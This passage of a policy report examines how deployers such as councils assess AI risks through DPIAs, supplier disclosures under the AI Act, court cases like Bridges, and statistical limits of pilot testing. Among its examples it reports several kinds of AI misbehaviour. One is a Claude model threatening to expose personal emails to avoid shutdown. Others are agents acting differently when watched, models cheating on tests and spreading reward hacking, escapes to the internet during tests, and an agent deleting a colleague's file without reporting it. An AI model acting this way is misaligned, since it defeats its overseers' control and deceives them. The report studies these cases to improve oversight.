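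In the most revealing example, several institutions had written DPIAs for security cameras outside buildings on streets where political demonstrations were likely to pass. Some of the assessments listed the demonstrators as a possible security risk to the institution. Almost none mentioned that cameras can put people off going to a protest, even though the EDPS's own guidance on DPIAs used this example.

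Four years later the EDPS asked 72 institutions for their most recent DPIAs. García Sánchez (2024), in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*, presented preliminary conclusions from the 79 documents that arrived. Thirty-one institutions had none to send. Among the 79:

- 37 fell short on assessing the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which is the main purpose of a DPIA
- 15 lacked the minimum content that the law requires, most often because they asked whether the processing was necessary but not whether it was proportionate
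- 45 contained some record of the data protection officer's input
- 3 recorded that anyone had consulted representatives of the people affected

García Sánchez also criticised DPIAs that relied too heavily on methods from information security. Many gave risks a numerical score without explaining where the number came from. Some assessors identified a risk and then ignored it in the assessment. Outside help didn't solve the problem, since every example of good practice the EDPS picked out came from a DPIA the institution had written itself.

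The 79 aren't a random sample. The EDPS asked only for DPIAs where the institution had decided not to consult it, so the cases that worried institutions most may be missing. The survey covered administrative data but not police and judicial work, as the EDPS explains on the page for its final report. Neither survey was about AI. But these institutions have data protection officers, official guidance and a regulator that reads their files, so I don't expect a typical small council to do much better.

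The most important finding for upstream models is the reliance on information security. A DPIA that takes its list of risks from a security team has no obvious place for an error such as a model making up an appeal deadline, because the error involves no break-in or data leak.

*Privacy impact assessment reports* (Wadhwa, 2012), written before the GDPR, reviewed published PIA reports from five countries. Wadhwa believed it was the first such review, and called for a central collection of reports and for case studies of how closely assessors follow their countries' official methods. Iwaya and colleagues cite the paper for the complaints that some organisations do PIAs merely out of duty, that companies publish almost none of them, and that there is little evidence that PIAs achieve their goals. Published reports are also a biased sample, because organisations have a good reason not to publish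 embarrassing PIAs.

### Snap's five assessments of My AI

The EDPS surveys cover many documents briefly, whereas the UK regulator's case against Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, covers successive versions of one document in detail. The product in that case was a chatbot built on another company's model.

Snap's chatbot, My AI, ran on technology from OpenAI. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, including children aged 13 to 17. According to the law firm Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, Snap produced its first DPIA for My AI only three days before the launch. It would have been very hard to redesign anything in that time, or to test the chatbot properly and act on the results.

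By October, Snap had written four versions. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) announced a provisional finding that the assessment before launch did not adequately cover the risks of generative AI, particularly to children. Slaughter and May's *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement* lists what the notice said Snap had failed to do:

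- describe systematically the nature, scope and context of the processing
- assess necessity and proportionality, particularly how generative AI changed the kind of data involved and what happened to them
- assess the risks to users, including the effect of targeted marketing on 13- to 17-year-olds
- identify measures to reduce those risks, including the compounded risks to teenagers

Anthony Collins adds that the fourth version still contained only a cursory table of risks, with no explanation of how Snap had arrived at the likelihood, severity or overall risk level. The EDPS made the same complaint a year later about many of the DPIAs it surveyed.

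Snap submitted a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023, and most of the ICO's final decision is about that version. *Snap My AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that the new version broke down the processing in much more detail, assessed the risks more fully, including those to teenagers, and explained the safeguards. It also reports that the DPIA covered how far general-purpose AI differed from Snap's earlier technology, including its effect on how much sensitive data Snap would process. The ICO (2024) decided in May 2024 that this DPIA complied with Article 35 and that there were no grounds for an enforcement notice.

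The rating with the most serious legal consequences was also disputed. More than one earlier version of the assessment concluded that My AI left a high residual risk to 13- to 17-year-olds, which would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO. Snap said it had recorded this conclusion in error and supported its explanation with a signed witness statement, which the ICO accepted.

All four failings concern what Snap wrote about its processing, rather than bad answers My AI gave to users. Snap could correct all four in a DPIA without asking the chatbot a question. The ICO's decision covers only compliance with Articles 35 and 36, and a lawyer at Pinsent Masons warned that it was not an "all clear" for My AI in general. The decision doesn't establish who first found bad answers from the chatbot, or whether a better DPIA before launch would have found them.

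The case is still some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny can improve an assessment. But the improvement took a preliminary enforcement notice, written submissions, an oral hearing and then follow-up questions that Snap answered in February 2024, a process no regulator could repeat for every chatbot. The final decision runs to 62 pages, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### Too late to change, or too early to test

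Snap's first DPIA came very late, and the usual advice is to start much earlier. But an assessor who starts early enough to influence the design may have no running system to test.

A Dutch assessment from 2025 shows the problem. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, commissioned a consultancy to carry out a DPIA of EduGenAI while SURF was still developing the service. EduGenAI gives users access to several language models. Some are open models that run on SURF's own computers, and others are commercial models in the cloud, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) summarises the result.

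The timing was good for the design, because the planned safeguards are much easier to build in from the start than to add after launch. The plans included removing IP addresses and other identifiers from users' questions, masking personal data before anything reached a model, and keeping chat history on the user's own device by default. Institutions would be able to block the cloud models, and the interface would include measures to stop people from trusting the answers too much.

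Privacy Company could not yet test the service's accuracy or its effect on human rights, through either the interface or the different models. It identified 12 risks and rated them all as low, provided that SURF meets a long list of development goals and the institutions help test whether the safeguards work. These ratings are reasonable forecasts about a service that didn't fully exist yet, and Privacy Company is open about the conditions. But someone who saw only the heading "12 low data protection risks" could easily mistake them for test results.

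The council faces the same trade-off when it buys its housing assistant.

| When the council assesses | What it can still change | What it can try out |
|---|---|---|
| Before it chooses a product | Whether to buy, from whom and on what terms | A demonstration, or the underlying model without the council's files |
| After it signs, before launch | Settings, access to files and staff checks, though leaving may be expensive | The finished assistant, on old or invented enquiries |
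| After launch | The same things, but tenants have already received letters | The assistant in real use |

Article 35 requires the assessment before the processing starts, which can be after the contract is signed. A council that waits for the second row can therefore comply with the law but lose its best chance to choose another supplier.

Data protection officers told the EDPS in 2020 that an institution can't always finish a DPIA before it signs a contract, because it needs the supplier's cooperation and may not get it until after signing. One suggested making the contract conditional on a successful DPIA, completed before any processing begins. Another proposed making the first interim payment conditional on the DPIA. Either would let the council test the finished assistant while it could still leave the contract, or at least withhold some of the money.

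The timing problem is a little easier with an upstream model, because the model usually exists long before the council's product does. The council can try the model with invented enquiries before choosing a supplier, and might find, for example, that it often ignores a date in a document it has just received. A good result would be less informative than a bad one, because the experiments on retrieval showed that models that behave well alone can fail once a search tool starts adding documents. The council would still have to test the finished assistant.

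That second test raises a privacy problem. Old enquiries contain tenants' names, health details and rent arrears, so running them through the assistant is already a use of personal data. The council may have to assess the trial itself before using its results in the impact assessment. It could remove the personal details or write fictional enquiries, but fictional enquiries tend to be clearer than real ones.

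Assessing twice is probably sensible, first for the design and later for the system the council is about to switch on. Some of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees already work this way. One reviews the risks in every sprint, a short cycle of planning and building software. A data protection officer quoted by the EDPS recommended checking that an early DPIA still describes the final product, since developers add and remove functions along the way.

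Many organisations don't reliably review their assessments, though. Of Hansen and colleagues' 29 respondents, 17 review a DPIA when the process changes and 15 when the information system changes. Sixteen review it at least once a year, and two never do. Hansen and colleagues say the 12 who don't review it after a process change would, on a strict reading of the rules, be breaking the law. Six interviewees in the other study said organisations do not review their DPIAs after finishing them. If nobody reviews an assessment like EduGenAI's, the tests it depends on may never happen, and its low ratings will remain unchanged.

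### A complete document and one that finds faults

Regulators mostly judge a DPIA on whether it is complete and well reasoned. They check that it describes the processing, covers the people affected, and explains its ratings and safeguards. They can do this from the document alone, but to judge whether the DPIA found a product's faults, they would also need to know what those faults were.

A thorough, well-reasoned report can easily identify fewer faults than a rough one. Suppose the housing assistant has ten serious faults. A consultant fills in all 30 fields of the council's form, with good reasons throughout, but identifies only one of the faults. A caseworker spends an afternoon using the assistant and writes two untidy pages that identify four.

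| | Fields completed | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's DPIA | 30 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Caseworker's notes | 5 of 30 | 4 of 10 |

A regulator would correctly accept the first document and reject the second under Article 35, although the notes would have protected more tenants.

A study could directly measure how well assessors find faults by using a product whose faults the researchers already knew, either because they had planted them or because later use had revealed them. The researchers would give several assessors the same product and documents, let them work as they normally do, and count the faults each one found. They would also have to count false alarms and give no credit for vague warnings, because otherwise an assessor could get full marks by writing that anything might go wrong.

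In their review, Iwaya and colleagues describe no study that measured how well assessments find faults. Most of the evidence they found comes from case studies and expert opinion, and they call for stronger research designs. The two newer studies didn't measure this either. Wairimu and colleagues recorded what professionals say about their work, and Hansen and colleagues note that their survey can't show what the results of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) look like.

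The closest thing to such a test is the EDPS's security camera example. The reviewers knew that one particular risk applied, and they checked whether the assessments mentioned it. Almost all of the assessments omitted it, even though it was in the official guidance. The result is discouraging, but it comes from a handful of documents, and the risk was a predictable effect of cameras that worked as intended. A model's fault could be easier to find, because anyone who tests the assistant and knows the rule could spot a wrong deadline, or much harder, because no guidance lists the faults of a particular model.

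Checking whether a DPIA is complete mainly helps to identify weak ones. Of the 79 DPIAs that the EDPS read, 37 contained no proper assessment of the risks to people, so they are unlikely to have dealt with a model fault that harms people. The other 42 did contain one, but we can't tell from this whether the assessors found any faults.

The same applies to better forms. The EDPB's draft template has fixed fields, which Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026) describes as a way to prompt complete, structured answers. The template may well help, since García Sánchez warns that "bad templates invariably make for bad DPIAs" and blames templates for several of the gaps in the 79 documents. However, one of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees said that a good template can make sure people enter all the required information but can't guarantee that it is correct.

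Assessments can be useful even when they don't find faults. Twenty-four of the 26 interviewees described benefits, mostly for the organisation, and eight said a DPIA shows managers what is going on inside their organisation. This could be quite valuable for a council with dozens of software products. Before anyone can test the model behind the housing assistant, somebody has to know that the model exists, which files it can access and which letters it helps to write.

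## What deployers learn from model suppliers

Suppose the developer of the model behind the housing assistant has found that, in 1% of tests, the model contradicts a document in its input. If the council had that figure for its impact assessment, it would know to check dates before the launch. The second condition is met if the supplier's information reveals the failure in this way. But the figure has to pass from the developer to the software company and then to the council, and EU law has different rules for each step.

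### What each company must pass on

Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to give documentation to the companies that build products on them. Annex XII lists the contents, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes as high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Under Annex XI, suppliers must also write a much more detailed file on their training methods and the reasons for their main design choices, but that file is only for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Trade secrecy can limit what product makers receive.

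Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties, and the code includes a Model Documentation Form. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, turns the parts of the form that the AI Office can request into 20 topics, from release date and licence to training data and energy use. The two closest to the council's problem are bias mitigation and measures against unsuitable data, but the list does not include the model's error rate.

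Article 13 covers the second step, from the product maker to the deployer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use, which under Article 15 must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under a recital of the Act, the instructions should also cover known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

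Article 13 is the most promising route for the 1% figure to reach the council, but the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. It concerns the accuracy of the whole product, so the software company can comply without passing on the developer's results for the model. Article 13 doesn't apply if the assistant only drafts letters and isn't high-risk. The GDPR separately requires the software company, as the council's processor, to help with the DPIA, but only with the information available to it.

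| Information | Product maker | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the training data | Public | Public |
| Annex XII documentation | Required, within the limits of trade secrecy | No guaranteed route |
| Annex XI file on training and design | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Accuracy of the finished product | Measures it | Required if the system is high-risk |
| Further test results, or access for testing | Mostly by agreement | Mostly by agreement |

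The last row includes the word "mostly" because of a rule that the EU amended in 2026. If the council starts using a general office assistant to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, the council legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the original provider must then tell the council about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give the council targeted access for testing.

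That is almost exactly what an assessor needs. However, the original provider is exempt from the duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. The council would also have all the other duties of a provider, which is a lot to take on for a list of faults.

### A bank that screens job applicants

Punzi and colleagues, working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, trace the supply chain for a recruitment system. In their example, a bank builds software on another company's language model. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant against the job and produces a shortlist. Human resources recruiters make the final decision. They must tell applicants what part the AI played and, if an applicant asks, explain the main elements of the decision.

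Suppose the model gives lower scores to people who write in a second language. The developer's documentation might describe the training data without mentioning this fault, because the developer may never have tested the model on CVs. The recruiters, who see only scores and a shortlist, would probably conclude that some applicants were weaker. The bank could find the fault by submitting CVs that differ only in how the applicant writes, and Punzi and colleagues suggest such tests with simulated applicants.

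To help the bank collect evidence, Punzi and colleagues break the Act's requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. For example, they ask whether the bank can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that another company's model performs. The bank can't do this with a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights and code private. It has to rely on the developer's documents and the bank's own tests of inputs and outputs. With an open model, it can also examine how individual parts of a CV affect the score. Nobody has yet tested the checklist with users, so it isn't clear how many faults it would reveal.

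This is also an easier case than the council's. If the human resources department belongs to the bank that built the software, a puzzled recruiter can phone the developers, whereas the council's caseworkers have to go through another company's support desk.

### What developers publish

A deployer can also bypass any intermediate suppliers and read what the developer has published. Many developers release a system card or model card with each new model, a document that describes the model and its test results.

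*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on these disclosures, scoring 13 developers on 100 items of public information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two aren't directly comparable because 55 of the 2025 items were new and some others were stricter. The 2025 index still seems to be the latest edition, and *What Carries Forward?*, an audit from October 2026, uses its indicators.

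Thirty-six of the items concern "downstream" matters, such as how people use the model and what effects follow. Developers disclosed 17.8 of these on average, with a range from 7 to 33.

| Downstream topic | Average share of items disclosed |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for companies and people using the model | 75% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| How the model should behave | 67% |
| Monitoring and incident reporting after release | 43% |
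| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| Amount and type of use | 25% |

A council can therefore find out fairly easily which uses of a model are prohibited, but it will have much more trouble finding out what happened when other organisations used the model.

The index covers failure rates in a different part, on risks, where developers scored 32% on average. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough information for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

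These scores are an imperfect guide to what a customer can learn. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure reporting effort. Paying customers may also receive more information in confidence. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* website reports that developers selling mainly to businesses are considerably more open, which is encouraging for deployers. But Microsoft, which sells Copilot to many public bodies, declined to take part.

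Anthropic's disclosures for Claude 4, its flagship model when the index was compiled, illustrate what a fairly open developer of leading models provides. Wan and colleagues credited Anthropic with publishing risk tests, naming outside evaluators, linking its safeguards to particular risks and measuring how well those safeguards work. From these disclosures, a council could learn which dangers Anthropic had looked for, but it could not rerun the tests to see whether the results held for housing enquiries.

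### Do published failure rates carry over?

Developers' safety tests mostly concern much larger dangers than errors such as a wrong appeal deadline. Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that could spread widely across society. A hospital that wants to know how often a model leaves an allergy out of a discharge letter is unlikely to find the answer in the results of these tests.

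Some published tests are still useful as warnings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal to pursue. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the plan. A council could reasonably decide on this evidence not to give an AI agent access to staff email.

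But the council can't infer its own assistant's failure rate from such an experiment, because the assistant drafts letters and would not normally encounter a plan to shut it down. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise, so a test could underestimate the failure rate.

Tests of ordinary tasks are closer to the council's work, and MÖVE gives some idea of how well such results transfer. Dalerci and colleagues at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer, gave 39 models questions in German with a text to answer them from, and measured what share of the claims in each answer the text supported. The average was 76% for each of two sets of questions with short texts, but 54% for questions about German laws, where the texts ran to about 5,500 words. One small model, Qwen3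 4B, fell from 88% to 63%, and its rank for overall answer quality fell from first on one of the short sets to 20th on the laws.

A council that knew only the figure for short texts would expect far too much of a model that has to read a long allocations policy. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the AI model that judged the answers marked down correct paraphrases. Many of the models are also old now. But the change in ranking is a good reason not to choose a model for one task based on how well it did on another.

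These figures also describe models on their own rather than as part of a product, and the retrieval experiments showed how much adding documents can change a model's behaviour. For a hospital, the mix of patients matters too. Raman and colleagues cite research in which melanoma-detection models were more accurate on lighter skin, so good overall accuracy could hide poor accuracy for patients with darker skin.

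Even good figures help only if deployers read them. Dalerci and colleagues report from their own work with German public bodies that media coverage and country of origin often drive the choice of model.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered what a public body must do when its supplier won't provide enough information. South Wales Police put cameras on vans and poles at public events and used NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC, to compare passing faces with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, the software raised an alert and an officer compared the pictures before anyone acted. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

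Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He went to court with the support of the campaign group Liberty. Among other things, he argued that the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, though he didn't claim to know that it did.

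The force knew very little about this. Its initial equality assessment, written in April 2017, raised no concerns, and the force never wrote another. In its defence it relied on a review by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who examined 290 alerts from about a year of deployments and found that 208 were false. Alerts for women were false more often (82%) than alerts for men (66%), though many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. Edgell also found that 98.5% of the people in false alerts were "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias.

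The figures can't support that conclusion, because they leave out everyone who walked past without triggering an alert. About 3 of the 208 false alerts involved people from other ethnic groups. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people, of whom 1,500 were from those groups. The false alert rates would be equal:

3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2% and 205 ÷ 98,500 ≈ 0.2%

But if only 500 people from those groups had walked past, their rate would be 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%, three times the rate for white people. To protect privacy, the force immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match, so it couldn't tell which scenario was closer to the truth or check for bias.

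NEC had more information but wouldn't release all of it. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He declined to give the data's exact make-up, size and sources, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without thoroughly evaluating that make-up. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only because of the lawsuit.

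The lower court had rejected the equality argument, partly because there was no firm evidence of bias in this software. The Court of Appeal thought this "put the cart before the horse". Public authorities in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their policies may affect different groups, and must make reasonable enquiries about what they don't yet know. The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but said the force could not delegate its duty to NEC. The force had never checked the software for unacceptable bias, either itself or through an independent body. Having an officer check each match was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

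The court also found the force's DPIA inadequate, but for a different reason. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, which breached the right to private life. The force had assumed in its DPIA that there was no such breach, so it hadn't properly assessed the risks or the measures against them. The Information Commissioner's lawyer had also criticised the DPIA for ignoring possible racial and gender bias, but the judges ruled that this was outside the ground of appeal. *Bridges* is therefore weak authority for the idea that a DPIA must investigate a supplier's model. The force had to investigate the model because of its equality duty, which a shop with the same cameras would not have.

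After the judgment, Liberty's solicitor said that face recognition "discriminates against people of colour", the Law Gazette reported. The court hadn't decided whether this software did. It put the burden of finding out on the government rather than the person affected, a choice Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*.

NEC's training data may not have shown whether its software was biased. A balanced set of faces makes bias less likely, but it doesn't show how often the finished software confuses two people. The National Physical Laboratory later measured false match rates by group for the police's custody photo search, and South Wales Police needed that kind of result. NEC could have supplied such figures, or helped an independent laboratory produce them, without revealing where it got its photographs.

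### Why suppliers withhold information

NEC's reason, commercial secrecy, is common because details of training data and methods can help competitors. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and that publishing a model's risks could make it easier for harmed customers to sue. Some developers also cite security, which is a good reason to withhold information that would help people misuse a model, such as a list of prompts that get past its safeguards.

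Most of these reasons don't apply very well to what the council wants. A criminal gains nothing from knowing that a model contradicts its documents 1% of the time, and a competitor gains little. The fear of lawsuits does apply, because the same figure would help a tenant's lawyer show that the supplier knew about the fault.

Companies under similar pressures also disclose very different amounts. IBM disclosed all 34 items about how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none. IBM may have less to lose by disclosing, since the developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used.

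Where secrecy is justified, suppliers can still show test results to a customer in confidence. The AI Act already lets authorities see the Annex XI file in confidence, but nothing guarantees that a deployer will hear about a fault described in it. Suppliers can also pay for an outside audit and share the conclusions, though the evaluators' access limits what they can find. Five of the 13 developers in the index name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks.

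A deployer's most practical option is probably to require disclosure in the contract. The council could ask for failure rates on tasks that resemble its own, a description of the test conditions, a list of known failure modes, and prompt notice of new ones. Under the AI Act, developers and the makers of high-risk products are expected to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the product maker needs. A group of public buyers has drafted model contract clauses with the Commission's support. The AI Office is also meant to recommend voluntary terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it hasn't published any.

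Contract terms depend on bargaining power, which most customers of model developers lack. Dutch public institutions negotiated jointly with Microsoft over Copilot, but a single council buying fifty licences will usually have to accept the standard terms. Data protection officers told the EDPS that suppliers sometimes won't cooperate until the customer has signed, when the customer has even less to bargain with.

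### Faults that the supplier doesn't know about

A supplier can't disclose a fault it hasn't found, whatever its contract requires. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal the behaviour behind its 2026 security incidents, so the system card would have omitted it even if Anthropic had disclosed everything it knew. Other faults appear only once deployers connect the model to their own tools.

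Researchers still understand little about how training choices lead to unfair results, so a council that received the whole Annex XI file might not be able to predict anything from it. Raman and colleagues want developers to fund research into these effects and to disclose whom they supply, so that outsiders can study the results. They also warn that disclosure can do harm if it reveals sensitive information or takes too much effort to use. A housing office, for example, doesn't have time to read several hundred pages about a model's training to find one relevant sentence.

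Deployers have some of the information that developers lack. Wan and colleagues note that IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the index, said they lack information from their customers about how people use their models. If fifty councils each notice a few wrong deadlines and correct them without telling the developer, the developer may never learn that its model has a problem, and the next council will receive the same documentation, with no mention of the errors.

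Fuller disclosure would still help deployers look for unknown faults, provided that developers described their tests properly. If a system card shows that the developer tested the model only on documents of a page or two, the council knows that the developer has not checked how the model handles a 40-page allocations policy, and can start its own tests there.

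## What a deployer's own tests can reveal

A council that learns nothing useful from its supplier can still test the assistant itself. It might run a few hundred old enquiries through the assistant, or have some caseworkers use it for a month and report anything odd. Whether these tests reveal a fault in the model depends on how often the fault occurs, how well people recognise it, and how many times they use the assistant.

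### The chance of noticing a fault

Let p be the share of uses in which the fault occurs, and q the chance that somebody recognises it when it does. The chance that a single use produces a failure that somebody recognises is p × q, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − pq. Suppose also that the uses are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n uses without anyone noticing a failure is then (1 − pq) multiplied by itself n times. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of noticing at least one failure:

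P(at least one noticed) = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

A test of fifty enquiries is likely to reveal a common fault. In the earlier example, the assistant gave the wrong deadline in 12 of 200 letters, or 6%. A caseworker who checks every date against the 28-day rule will recognise nearly all of these errors, so q is close to 1. The chance that fifty enquiries reveal at least one wrong deadline is therefore 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%.

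Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose that once in 10,000 uses, the model makes up an allegation about a tenant, such as violence towards a neighbour. The council runs a pilot with 30 caseworkers, the size of one pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and each of them sends the assistant 10 prompts a day for 20 working days:

30 × 10 × 20 = 6,000 prompts

If the caseworkers recognise every made-up allegation, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.9999^6,000, or about 45%. If they recognise one in ten, pq falls to 1 in 100,000 and the chance falls to about 6%. One in ten may be realistic for caseworkers who read a summary instead of the file.

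If fifty councils ran the same pilot, they would send 300,000 prompts in total. Even if staff recognised only one failure in ten, the chance of at least one being noticed would be about 95%. But each council would still have only a 6% chance of noticing one itself, so on average about three of the fifty would. The other 47 would launch the assistant without knowing about the fault unless the councils pooled their reports. Pooling might also help those three, because a manager would find it harder to dismiss three odd summaries from different councils as a fluke than to dismiss one.

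### How often people recognise a failure

Nobody seems to have measured q for caseworkers, but specialists who look for misbehaviour in AI agents have found that how much they detect depends heavily on how they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes audits of hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. Some models cheat by looking up the solution online. The US standards agency, NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from one well-known set of exercises, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The security firm Dreadnode then gave 23 tasks to 22 models and checked every run individually. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating.

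These percentages have different denominators and come from different models, so the earlier audits did not necessarily miss 99% of the cheating. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a low reported rate can partly reflect a weak search. In its review, NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but warned that its tool might have missed others.

Even a company looking for a specific problem in its own records can miss cases. When Anthropic first searched for Claude models that had got onto the internet during hacking tests, it checked about 141,000 transcripts and found three serious incidents. In August, while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked. The models in these transcripts also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them.

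A council can estimate its own q with fairly little effort. It could mix 20 drafts with known errors in with the real ones, without telling caseworkers which are which, and count how many of the 20 they catch. If they catch five, q is roughly 25% for errors of that kind. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly checks the AI monitor it uses to find cheating against cases that people have already identified. UK AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

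The council could also have a second AI model compare each draft with the tenant's file, which would make it practical to check thousands of drafts rather than dozens. The checking model would have its own q, which could be very low, as it was when Anthropic tried a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident.

### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose the council tests the assistant n times and finds no failures at all. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the same formula shows how far above. Assume for now that staff recognise every failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)^n. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

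(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a deployer runs n tests and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 clean tests, the bound is 0.6%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 tests would be less than 5%. This doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 0.6%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower.

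If staff recognise only a fraction q of failures, a trial of n cases with no recognised failures puts a limit of 3/n on pq, so the upper bound on the failure rate p becomes 3/(nq).

| Uses with no failure reported | Upper bound if staff recognise every failure | Upper bound if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

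The bounds are more useful once the council knows how many letters it will send. If it sends 100,000 a year, a pilot of 6,000 prompts in which caseworkers found no failures is compatible with up to 50 of them being harmful, or 500 if caseworkers recognise only one failure in ten. Fifty harmful letters might be acceptable if each contained only a clumsy phrase, but not if each made a false allegation of violence.

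By the same rule, to put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of a fault, a council would need to run 30,000 tests without finding one, and be certain to recognise the fault if it occurred. A pilot of 6,000 prompts therefore doesn't establish that such a risk is "very unlikely", though an assessor who rates it that way may well be right.

### Similar tests and shared mistakes

Both formulas assume that uses are independent, but in a real pilot they are often related. Thirty caseworkers in one housing office will ask about many of the same things, and some will copy prompts that worked for a colleague.

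Suppose the assistant always fails on 4% of the types of enquiry the office receives and never fails on the rest. If the council tests fifty different types once each, it has an 87% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.96^50). If it instead tests five types ten times each, the chance falls to 18% (1 − 0.96^5), because the last nine runs of each type only repeat the first. Real models vary between runs, so repeating a test can reveal a failure that the first run missed, but testing a new type of enquiry is usually more useful.

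Recognition can go wrong in the same way. A caseworker who wrongly believes that the appeal period is 14 days will approve every letter that makes that mistake. The council would be more likely to catch the error if a second caseworker who knows the correct period checked the letters than if the first tested a thousand more prompts.

In groups of AI agents, one failure can also cause others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection, since most agents copied one even when it was labelled as rejected. If a council runs dozens of agents that read each other's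 work, their results therefore don't count as dozens of separate tests, and the amount of cheating might vary from none to widespread between trials.

When failures cluster in one kind of enquiry, the council can sometimes detect them with fewer tests. Suppose the assistant gets something wrong in 1 letter in 200, but only when it has to read the 40-page allocations policy, which happens with 1 enquiry in 50. It then fails on 25% of those enquiries. Testing 100 random enquiries has about a 39% chance of revealing the fault, while testing ten that involve the long policy has about a 94% chance.

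The council's local knowledge is useful here because caseworkers know which policies contradict each other and which files contain two people with the same name. A short list of difficult cases from them may reveal more than a month of ordinary use, though the council can't use the results to estimate how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use.

### Fifty tests of an agent

Public test results give a rough idea of how common one kind of misbehaviour is. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The forms of cheating described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent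 that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table applies the formula to a deployer that runs fifty comparable tasks.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of noticing a case in 50 runs | If the tester recognises one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 33% | 4% |
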